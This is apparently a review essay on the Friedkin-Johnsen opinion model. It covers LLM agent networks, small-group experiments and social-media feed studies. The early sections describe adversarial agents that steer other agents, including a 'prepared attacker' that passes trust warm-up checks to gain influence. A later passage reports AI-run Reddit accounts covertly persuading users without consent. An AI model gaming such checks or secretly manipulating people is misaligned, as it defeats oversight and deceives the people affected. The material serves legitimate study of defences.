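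| Attacker's position | Weight if others' susceptibility is 0.5 | Weight if it is 0.8 | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Fully connected network | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Edge of a star | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Changed answers and average opinions are different quantities, so only the order of the rows can be compared across the three columns, and it is the same in all of them. When the attacker is at the hub, the other agents read only the attacker, so they cannot correct one another. An attacker at the edge can influence the others only through the hub, which also reads four other agents. Many real systems use a central agent to coordinate the rest, and these systems are the most exposed if that agent is compromised.

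### Defences

Adding agents reduces the attacker's influence but requires more computation. It helps least when the attacker is the hub. With a susceptibility of 0.5, going from four agents to eight cuts the attacker's weight from 0.44 to 0.23 in a fully connected network, but only from 0.63 to 0.56 if the attacker is the hub. Abedini and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments.

A second defence is to make the other agents harder to persuade. A designer can give them stricter instructions, have them check answers against a verified database, or tell them to examine a claim before accepting it. In the experiments, telling agents to be more stubborn and more persuasive generally made the attacker less successful, though it helped Ministral-3-14B only a little.

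Even without an attacker, stubborn agents find it harder to agree. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.44 between stubborn moves and reaching consensus in games where language models tried to agree on a colour. Part of that correlation follows from the study's definition of a stubborn move, which is one where an agent picks a different colour from most of its neighbours.

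The third defence gives less weight to unreliable agents. The system's owner sets questions with known answers, scores each agent on the answer it gives before reading any messages, and attaches a trust score to its messages. The other agents have instructions to follow trusted agents instead of a simple majority. Abedini and colleagues tried three versions:

- **Warm-up:** each agent first answers ten test questions. Its score is the square of its accuracy, so 80 per cent accuracy gives 0.64, and the score then stays fixed.
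- **Random checks:** every agent starts with a score of 0.5, and the owner updates the scores on a random fifth of the questions during normal work.
- **Both:** the warm-up sets the first scores, and random checks update them.

They also tested a prepared attacker, which recognizes the warm-up and answers it correctly. The table shows the attacker's success rate, averaged over the three positions, when the other agents were moderately stubborn and persuasive.

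| Language model | No trust scores | Random checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, prepared attacker | Both, prepared attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

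Against an ordinary attacker, the warm-up worked for all five language models, and random checks worked for four. Against a prepared attacker, fixed trust scores were much worse than no trust scores, because the other agents followed an attacker with a high score. Random checks undid most of this damage, but for the last three language models the attacker still did better than with no trust scores.

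Abedini and colleagues argue that random checks alone avoid the problem, because there is no warm-up to exploit, but adapt more slowly. All three versions need a central owner who knows the answers to some questions, and an open network of independent agents may not have one.

### A bias that all agents share

Agents that run the same language model may all lean the same way on a topic. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested how much this matters with the rule

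zᵢ(t+1) = α zᵢ(t) + β nᵢ(t) + γ zᵢ(0) + δ b.

Here nᵢ is the average opinion of the agents that agent i reads, zᵢ(0) is agent i's starting opinion, and b is a bias shared by all agents. The four weights add up to 1. In some versions, agents also gave more weight to neighbours with similar opinions.

The researchers ran discussions of climate change, vaccines and gun control among 30 agents. They used small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, assigned each agent a stance, and scored its posts with a separate language model. They then compared how well different versions of the rule predicted new discussions:

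- Adding the shared bias cut the error in the predicted average opinion by 81 to 88 per cent for Llama and 56 to 66 per cent for Qwen. It usually helped for Gemma too, but slightly raised the error on climate change.
- Adding the starting opinion made almost no difference, so the Friedkin-Johnsen rule did about as well as DeGroot's.
- Adding a preference for similar views changed the error by a few per cent at most, and had no measurable effect once the rule included the bias. The agents read a random sample of their neighbours' posts, so this does not test what happens when agents choose whom to read.

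If all agents start at the same opinion z₀, they settle at (γz₀ + δb)/(γ + δ) under the rule. For Llama on gun control, γ is 0.038, δ is 0.289 and b is 0.85, so a group that starts at −1 would settle at about 0.63. Across the nine combinations of language model and topic, the starting opinion has at most 12 per cent of the weight in the final opinion.

This result is compatible with Abedini and colleagues' good fits. Combining the last two terms of the rule into one fixed opinion per agent gives a Friedkin-Johnsen rule with a different innate opinion. Abedini and colleagues' ordinary agents started from their own answers, which already reflected their training, whereas Probine and colleagues' agents drifted away from the starting opinions they were assigned. The opinion an agent would hold without social influence may therefore depend more on its training than on its assigned stance.

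Pokharel and Dantu likewise estimated each agent's fixed opinion from the discussion instead of assuming it was the agent's first answer. For Llama-3.1-70B, this raised the share of changes explained in new discussions from 4 to 44 per cent, but for gpt-oss-20b it made the predictions much worse.

A shared bias can decide what a group agrees on. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026), groups of 20 agents usually reached consensus, but DeGroot's model did no better than chance at predicting whether they would end up for, against or neutral. The agents leaned against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, whichever side most of them started on. They did converge at the speed predicted from the network's eigenvalues.

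Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small language models changed the probability they gave a statement after reading another agent's probability for it. A drift of 0.01 per exchange barely affects a prediction of the next step, but adds up to 0.3 over 30 exchanges. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, four of the eight models ended up giving high probabilities to false statements.

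Dhayalkar also found that the network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average. One would expect this in averaging models with mutual ties, where connectivity mainly affects how fast opinions converge, but Dhayalkar treats it as a failure of classical theory. The stronger evidence against plain averaging is that, for some of the language models, the final average hardly depended on the starting one.

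### Setting stubbornness and recovering it

Instructions control an agent's stubbornness imprecisely. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, instead store each agent's opinion as a number between 0 and 1 outside the language model. The language model turns the speaker's number into a short comment. In a second step, a language model estimates the opinion behind the comment, and a formula then updates the listeners' numbers.

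The formula treats an agent's innate opinion as if it were κ remarks. Each remark the agent hears counts as one, and the weight of earlier remarks falls by 30 per cent whenever a new one arrives. The remarks it has heard therefore never add up to more than 1/0.3 = 3.33, and in the long run the agent's stubbornness is

κ / (κ + 3.33).

This gives 0.23 for κ = 1 and 0.83 for κ = 16. Without forgetting, the remarks would accumulate until they outweighed any innate opinion, and the agents would eventually all agree.

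Akbar and colleagues estimated κ from the conversation by comparing each listener's movement with the speaker's stored opinion. They tested seven values of κ with four language models. The estimates were always in the right order, but most were too low. A κ of 32 was estimated at 25 to 30, which barely changes the stubbornness, but a κ of 1 was estimated at 0.3 to 0.5, which lowers stubbornness from 0.23 to between 0.08 and 0.13. The method is therefore better at ranking agents than at measuring how persuadable the least stubborn ones are.

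In groups with both stubborn and persuadable agents, the Friedkin-Johnsen equilibrium explained 93 to 99 per cent of the variation in final opinions. Because a formula updates the opinions, this result shows that they are largely preserved when put into words and read back. It doesn't show that language models average opinions on their own.

Small errors in that translation can build up. With κ = 0.1 and a starting average of 0.50, agents using GPT-5.4 agreed on 0.50 and those using GPT-5.4 mini on 0.44, but those using Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 0.15 and those using Llama 4 Scout on 0.01. The GPT models exaggerated opinions on both sides, so their errors largely cancelled. With Claude, a mild opinion of 0.35 came across as 0.24, while opinions on the other side came across roughly as intended.

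If every comment comes across as lower than intended by e, the settled average falls by 3.33e/κ, as long as it stays within the scale. An error of 0.01 lowers the average by 0.33 when κ is 0.1, but by only 0.002 when κ is 16. Stubborn agents shift less because their innate opinions keep pulling them back.

Akbar and colleagues invented the dispute about transport in a fictional town so that the language models would not be strongly biased toward either side. The drift therefore probably comes from how the models write and read opinions. Some of the shared bias that Probine and colleagues measured may have the same cause or come from the language model that scored the posts.

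### Averaging, reasoning and people

An agent that finds a mistake in its answer may state the same new probability as one that only averages its opinion with those of others. To tell them apart, researchers can change the wording of a message while keeping its number the same. In Dhayalkar's simulations based on Qwen2.5-3B, the final average was 0.30 when agents stated their opinions assertively and 0.61 when they hedged. A rule that averages only the numbers, with fixed weights, would give the same result in both cases.

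Dhayalkar also found that 22 to 68 per cent of updates, depending on the language model, landed outside the range between the agent's own opinion and the one it read. The language model's own bias could explain many of these. But a fixed bias does not easily explain the 4 to 38 per cent of all updates that left the range in the direction opposite to the one in which the agent drifted when it read no message.

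Groups of agents are even weaker evidence about people, because thirty copies of one language model share the same training and lack the different histories of thirty people. Probine and colleagues warn against using agents as substitutes for people without separate checks. Agents also differ from people in how readily they conform. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that language models that could reliably solve a task gave in to a group 10.4 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment. Each model conformed more on tasks it found harder, so the comparison depends on which questions are chosen.

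A simulation of a human network therefore needs susceptibilities estimated from people. Akbar and colleagues' method could use these estimates because it sets stubbornness outside the language model, but the agents' comments could still distort the result.

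## How the model compares with experiments on people and platforms

Researchers can't set a person's stubbornness as Akbar and colleagues set an agent's, so they have to measure it. In *Assessing the Model*, Friedkin and Johnsen (2011) describe experiments in which groups of two, three or four people discussed an issue. Participants reported their opinions before and after the discussion, and said how much weight they had given to themselves and to each other. Friedkin and Johnsen then compared the model's predictions with those of a simple alternative, in which everyone ends up at the mean of the group's initial opinions.

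Wang and Kleinberg chose the model partly because of this work, calling it the only model of opinion dynamics whose predictions had been confirmed by a sustained line of experiments on people. But people in those experiments reported their own weights, as in the susceptibility form, so the results provide little evidence about the unit-weight form, which Wang and Kleinberg use.

### Thirty groups of four

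Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016), in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, recruited undergraduates at a large university on the US West Coast and assigned them at random to 30 groups of four. Each group discussed 15 choice dilemmas in random order. A choice dilemma asks how confident someone would have to be, from 0 to 100 per cent, before preferring a risky option with a high payoff to a safer one with a low payoff. Each discussion had three steps:

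1. The members privately wrote down their opinions.
2. They talked until their opinions settled, which took between 3 and 27 minutes.
3. They wrote down their final opinions, and each divided 100 units of influence among the four members, including themselves.

A member's stubbornness is the number of units they keep for themselves, divided by 100. Suppose Ann keeps 40. Friedkin's version of the rule gives weight 0.4 to her innate opinion, 0.24 to her current one and 0.36 to the other three people's opinions. Her final opinion is then 53 per cent her innate opinion (0.4/0.76) and 47 per cent the others' opinions. The model therefore gives Ann's innate opinion more weight than the 40 per cent she reported.

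Across 1,800 cases, the predicted final opinions had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual ones, although Friedkin and colleagues fitted none of the model's parameters to the final opinions. Some of that agreement arises because people who start with higher opinions tend to end with higher ones. Changes in opinion are harder to predict, and for these the correlation was 0.81, so the model explained about two thirds of their variation. People moved somewhat further than predicted, with each predicted point of change corresponding to about 1.16 points of actual change for a given starting opinion.

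These are not forecasts, because the participants reported their weights after the discussion, when they already knew how far they had moved. Someone who hadn't moved could reasonably keep all 100 units, and the model would then correctly predict no movement. A stricter test would use the weights from earlier discussions to predict the next one.

On average, members kept about 64 units, which gives a susceptibility of 0.36. In the unit-weight form, someone with 32 ties of weight 1, the average in Chitra and Musco's Reddit network, has a susceptibility of 0.97. In the earlier example of two opposed groups with nine tenths of their ties inside their own group, the students' susceptibility of 0.36 would leave polarization at 81 per cent of the innate spread. Halving the ties between the groups would raise polarization by only a tenth.

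Stubbornness also changed during the experiment. Members whose opinions had counted for more in earlier discussions were more stubborn in the next one. After the first issue, members with 10 percentage points more influence were about 5 points more stubborn, and after 14 issues the difference was about 17 points. Part of that growth could come from fixed personalities, since an average over 14 issues measures a lasting trait better than a single issue does. But members who refused to move at all also became more common over the sequence. Growing confidence or boredom could explain this. The model assumes that susceptibility is constant, which seems more reasonable for one discussion than for a year on a platform.

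*How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences* (Friedkin and Bullo, 2017) applied the model to questions with a right answer that one group member can explain to the others. Groups still sometimes settle on a wrong answer. *The Dynamics of Opinion* (Medina, 2017) reports Friedkin as saying that people who know a topic well are hard to sway, while those who don't can be led by anyone who seems authoritative. Susceptibility therefore depends on both the person and the issue, so a value measured on choice dilemmas may be wrong for vaccines or immigration. Friedkin and co-authors later had groups discuss images of nine animals and two nations, Russia and North Korea, and reported that the settled attitudes rarely fell outside the model's limits.

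### From four people to millions

In a small-group experiment with four people, everyone hears everyone else and keeps talking until opinions settle. Platform users see posts from a changing selection of people, many of whom never see theirs, and can scroll past any of them. The experiments therefore test how people combine opinions they have listened to, but not which opinions platform users pay attention to or how much attention each one gets.

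These experiments also do not settle how influence grows with the number of people who hold an opinion. Under averaging, an opinion's influence is proportional to the share of a person's contacts who hold it. Starnini and colleagues describe a dispute among social psychologists, who model the chance of adopting an opinion as proportional to that share raised to a power. Some think the power is below 1, which gives small minorities a disproportionate effect, and others think it is above 1. If 4 per cent of a user's contacts support a fringe position, the user is 4 per cent as likely to adopt it under averaging as a user whose contacts all support it. That figure is 20 per cent if the power is 1/2 and 0.16 per cent if the power is 2. The expected effect of an outsider with a few accounts could therefore be more than a hundred times larger under one power than under the other. These rules are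 much harder to tell apart in a group of four, where the smallest minority is a quarter of the group, than in a large network.

Individuals may not average their opinions with others' at all, even if groups appear to. Chacoma and Zanette (2015), in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, recorded 85 people's numerical answers to 20 questions before and after they learned someone else's answer. As Starnini and colleagues summarize the results, most people kept their answer, fewer compromised, and fewer still adopted the other answer. Their response depended on the difference in confidence, not on the distance between the answers.

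A model can predict the average opinion well and still be wrong about the polarization, P. Suppose ten people at 0 hear an opinion of 1, and six stay at 0, three move to 0.5 and one moves to 1. Their average is now 0.25, the same as if everyone had a susceptibility of 0.25. But if everyone did, all ten would be at 0.25 and P would be 0, whereas the actual P is 1.125.

Surveys can be used to test the model on whole countries. Starnini and colleagues report that Gestefeld and co-authors found very stable distributions of opinion in the European Social Survey, differing less between years than between countries or topics. Neither consensus nor division into two extreme camps was common. Stable disagreement fits the Friedkin-Johnsen model. However, surveys that follow the same people show that individuals often change their answers, while at the model's equilibrium nobody does. The model can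 fit both findings only if innate opinions keep changing or what people say varies randomly.

The distributions also often had five peaks: one in the centre, one at each end and one between the centre and each end. Averaging tends to fill the gaps between such peaks. The model could reproduce them only if innate opinions were already clustered or if people favoured certain numbers on a survey scale.

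### Why innate opinions and susceptibility are hard to estimate

On a platform, researchers can't ask millions of users to divide up 100 units of influence. They have to infer influence from posts, which usually show only which side someone is on. Xing, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations*, assuming that people say yes when their opinion is at least 0.5 and no otherwise.

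Consider three people who each start at their innate opinion and listen only to one account, fixed at 1:

| Innate opinion | Stubbornness | Settled opinion | Answers over time | Settled opinion if the account moves to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | no, yes, yes | 0.475 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.52 | no, yes, yes | 0.470 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | no, yes, yes | 0.685 |

Their answers are identical, although the second person is eight times as stubborn as the third. If the account becomes slightly more moderate, only the first two switch back to no. A researcher who had seen only their answers couldn't have predicted this difference.

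Xing and colleagues divide innate opinions and stubbornness into a few levels and use a computer to check which combinations could have produced the observed answers, allowing for a small error. They don't try to find the one true combination. If none fits, they can rule out the whole range of models that the combinations represent, but a fit shows only that the model might be right. In a simulation with ten people, two levels of innate opinion and four of stubbornness, there were about a billion combinations, and more than one still fitted after nine rounds of answers.

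Even this assumes that the researcher roughly knows who influences whom. Xing and colleagues used only simulated data. They note that online discussions typically yield just a few posts per person, and that researchers sort these into categories such as for, against and neutral. The computation usually finished faster when Xing and colleagues specified in advance which people were fully stubborn and what those people thought.

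Measuring opinions more precisely would not be enough to determine people's susceptibility if their opinions have already settled. Suppose someone's opinion is 0.6 and their friends' average is 0.2. In the susceptibility form, the person could have a susceptibility of 0 and an innate opinion of 0.6, a susceptibility of 0.2 and an innate opinion of 0.7, or a susceptibility of 0.5 and an innate opinion of 1. All three combinations fit the observed opinions exactly. But if a platform hid these friends, the person would end up at 0.6, 0.7 or 1, so the predicted effect of a filter bubble ranges from nothing to 0.4. Chitra and Musco get a single answer only because the unit-weight form fixes susceptibility in advance.

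A researcher has to see the friends' opinions change to separate the two quantities. If their average rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the person's opinion rises from 0.6 to 0.65, the susceptibility is 0.5, provided nothing else changed. A news story that moved both the person and the friends could produce the same figures, so randomized experiments are valuable here.

### Moving towards or away from opposing views

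Everything so far assumes that people move towards what they hear. Company leaders have publicly disagreed about this. *Should we burst our filter bubbles?*, an article from the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse (IAST), contrasts Jack Dorsey, who said as head of Twitter that his company should stop contributing to filter bubbles, with Mark Zuckerberg, who argued that showing people an article from the opposite perspective can deepen polarization.

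Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, tested both possibilities with one formula. On a scale from 0 to 1, a person who sees an opinion at distance d moves towards it by

α d (1 − γ d).

Here α is the persuasiveness of the message and γ measures how quickly it falls with distance. If γ is 0, the movement is proportional to the distance, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. If γ is above 1, people move away from any opinion further than 1/γ from their own.

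For the first of two experiments, the researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 199 people in the Netherlands who were interested in politics. The participants gave their opinions on development aid and on tax deals with multinationals, read a short argument in the form of a Facebook post, and gave their opinions again. The average estimates were about 0.21 for α and 1.24 for γ, which imply these movements:

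| Distance from the argument | Movement towards it |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.031 |
| 0.4 | 0.042 |
| 0.6 | 0.032 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 |
| 1.0 | −0.050 |

People moved most towards arguments at a moderate distance from their own opinion. They moved away only when the distance exceeded about 80 per cent of the scale, and Keijzer and colleagues describe the evidence for moving away as weak. A simpler rule without γ predicted the responses just as well. Under that rule, people moved only about 4 per cent of the distance, far less than the students in the discussion groups.

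The wording of an argument affected how people's opinions moved, which an averaging model can't represent because it contains only the position of a message. The researchers wrote each argument in two versions. One used moral language about harm and fairness, which tends to appeal to the left, and the other used language about loyalty, authority and purity, which tends to appeal to the right. In the fitted model, people at either end of the political spectrum moved towards arguments in their own side's moral language, however far those arguments were from their own position. People at the far right moved away from arguments about harm and fairness even when they already agreed with the conclusion. A week later, among those who answered again, the wording no longer made a clear difference, but the effect of the arguments had, if anything, grown.

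In the second experiment, 272 people read statements that participants in the first had written. Their opinions changed no more than those of a control group who read nothing on the topic. These statements are more like ordinary posts than the researchers' arguments are, so people on a real platform may usually ignore a single post.

Other experiments also found more attraction than repulsion. Starnini and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Takács and co-authors in which participants were more likely to move towards other people's opinions than away from them. Neither a large difference of opinion nor dislike of the source reliably reversed this. The best-known exception is a field experiment by Bail and co-authors, published in 2018, in which conservatives on Twitter became more conservative after following a bot that reshared opposing views. The two results need not conflict, because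 Bail's participants saw a stream of messages from political opponents, while Takács's saw individual opinions.

Conversation may affect opinions differently from reading. In an experiment on wealth redistribution, Balietti and co-authors found that extended discussions narrowed the gaps between people's opinions, while short texts did not. Hobolt and co-authors had people in the United Kingdom discuss immigration on Zoom. Those in like-minded groups became more extreme in their opinions and more hostile to the other side, while those in mixed groups became less hostile.

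Averaging can produce more extreme opinions in like-minded groups. Suppose three people hold opinions of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and only the third is stubborn. All three settle at 0.8, and the average rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The unit-weight form with mutual ties can't produce this rise, because it keeps the average constant. The susceptibility form can, but it can't move anyone beyond 0.8. To reject that form, researchers would have to show that people moved beyond the most extreme opinion their group started with. Mäs and Flache explain such movements without repulsion. In their experiment, people exchanged arguments, and those on the same side gave each other new reasons for their position.

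### When bursting filter bubbles backfires

Suppose a platform introduces two people, at 0.2 and 0.8, who have never seen each other's posts. Whether they end up near agreement or in complete opposition depends on the distance at which they start to repel each other. Let α be 0.5. If repulsion starts only beyond a distance of 0.8, they move to 0.275 and 0.725 after one exchange, and closer still after a second. If it starts at 0.5, they move to 0.14 and 0.86 after one exchange. The larger gap then repels them more strongly, so the second exchange drives them to 0 and 1.

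Keijzer and colleagues simulated 50 people who started with random opinions and saw posts only from those whose opinions were closest to their own. With small bubbles, the threshold at which repulsion starts hardly mattered, because people rarely met anyone with a distant opinion. When people could meet about 80 per cent of the others, a high threshold led to consensus and a low one split the population into two groups at opposite ends of the scale.

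With the values estimated in the first experiment, larger bubbles led to less polarization across 10,000 runs. This supports bursting filter bubbles, but the result depends on people's starting opinions. If opinions are spread evenly over the scale, only 4 per cent of pairs are more than 0.8 apart. If half the population starts between 0 and 0.1 and the other half between 0.9 and 1, about half of all pairs are that far apart, and the same estimates imply that contact between the two groups pushes them further apart. The estimates are least certain at those distances, so they are least reliable as a basis for advice to a society split into two extreme camps.

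### Experiments on feeds

Platforms can test their own effects by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users. The largest such experiments, published in 2023, took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Nyhan and co-authors reduced the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of attitudes, including hostility to the other party and extremity of political views, changed detectably. In separate experiments, Guess and co-authors removed reshared posts from some users' feeds and gave others a chronological feed. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarization.

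These results are evidence against the idea that a moderately more varied feed quickly makes its user more moderate, but they are weaker evidence against the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which also predicts a small effect. Suppose 60 per cent of a user's feed comes from their own side, with an average opinion of 0.5, and the rest averages 0. The feed then averages 0.3. Replacing a third of the like-minded content with other content lowers this to 0.2. With the students' susceptibility of 0.36, the user's opinion falls by 0.036 on a scale from −1 to 1. If Facebook supplies only a quarter of the opinions the user hears, it falls by 0.009. Keijzer and Mäs cite browsing data showing that people read much of their online news on sites that don't personalize, which is one reason to expect Facebook's share to be modest.

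Starnini and colleagues add that Meta was taking special measures against misinformation during the 2020 campaign, so the feed used for comparison was not the usual one.

Experiments on X have since found effects. Piccardi and co-authors used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, without the company's help. They moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms up for some users and down for others. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party and users who saw more felt colder, both by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. This experiment changed the tone of the feed, while Nyhan and co-authors changed its sources, which may be why only this one affected hostility.

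In a study published in 2026, Gauthier and co-authors randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, the algorithm moved opinions in a conservative direction on which policies matter most, on the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and on the war in Ukraine. It did not detectably change hostility between the parties. The standard model covers this kind of shift in opinions on issues, but not the change in feelings about opponents found in the other experiment on X, because it has no variable for hostility.

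The effect was also one-sided, since switching the algorithm off for people who already used it did not move their opinions back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, opinions return to their old equilibrium when the old network is restored. Switching off the algorithm did not restore the network, because the feed had changed the users' own ties. This result fits the model's basic mechanism but not the versions in which a platform can undo its influence just by restoring the old ranking.

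### Influence campaigns

There is less evidence on outside actors, and most of it concerns exposure to messages rather than the hijacking of trusted accounts. Eady and co-authors (2023) linked surveys of American Twitter users to posts from Russian accounts that the users could have seen during the 2016 campaign. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, which was concentrated among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

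An averaging model would predict little effect from such a campaign, because the message cannot shift people who already agree with it, and most other users hardly saw it. But the study compared more exposed users with less exposed ones and was not a randomized experiment. If the campaign reached everyone indirectly, through friends or news coverage, that comparison would miss the effect. The study also did not test the attacks that Chen and Rácz model, in which the hijacked accounts belong to people whom others already listen to.

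Starnini and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mønsted and co-authors used bots to control how many different sources exposed Twitter users to a hashtag. A threshold explained adoption better than the assumption that each exposure works independently, so several accounts aimed at the same people may achieve more than the same number spread thinly. The averaging in the Friedkin-Johnsen model has no such threshold. In another experiment, Munger had bots reply to users who had posted racist tweets, and whether those users then posted fewer such tweets depended on the bot's profile. Two accounts with the same message can therefore have different weights, and a campaign can choose profiles with more weight.

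Accounts run by AI can also fit each message to its reader. From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran such accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. According to the researchers' draft, the accounts earned deltas three to six times as often as human commenters. Moderators and users objected that nobody had consented, and the researchers decided not to publish. People who post on that forum have asked for counterarguments, so the figures probably overstate what the same accounts could do elsewhere. The models of outside actors are about whether changed opinions last and spread, which the experiment didn't measure.

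### One feed or every feed

Most of these experiments change what one user sees while that user's friends carry on as before. But the models' strongest claims are about what happens when everyone's feed changes at once and people pass the effect on to one another.

The two-group example shows how much the effect of changing what one person hears can differ from the effect of changing what everyone hears. Each person has an innate opinion of 1 or −1, and at first 90 per cent of what they hear comes from their own group. The table gives the opinion of someone in the first group before any change, after that person's share alone falls to 80 per cent, and after everyone's share does.

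| Susceptibility | Before | Only this user's feed changes | Everyone's feed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.025 |

The change for everyone is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ar), where a is susceptibility and r is the share of one's own group in the new feed minus the other group's share. This factor is between 1.3 and 2.5 in the table, but it grows quickly when a platform strengthens a bubble. It is about 34 when susceptibility is 0.99 and feeds are 99 per cent like-minded.

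If people are about as stubborn as the students Friedkin and colleagues studied, experiments on single users come fairly close to measuring the full effect. But such experiments could miss most of it if people are as persuadable as they are in the unit-weight form of the model.

A Facebook experiment provides some evidence that indirect effects can be large. Before the 2010 US congressional elections, Bond and co-authors showed messages about voting to 61 million users, some of whom also saw which of their friends had voted. The messages affected recipients' friends too, and this indirect effect on turnout was larger than the direct one. However, voting is a single act that most people approve of, and political opinions may not spread as easily.

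Chitra and Musco's central prediction could be hard to test, even with an experiment on a whole network. In the last row of the table, changing everyone's feed cuts polarization by about three quarters, but each person's opinion moves by only 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, which a survey would be unlikely to detect.
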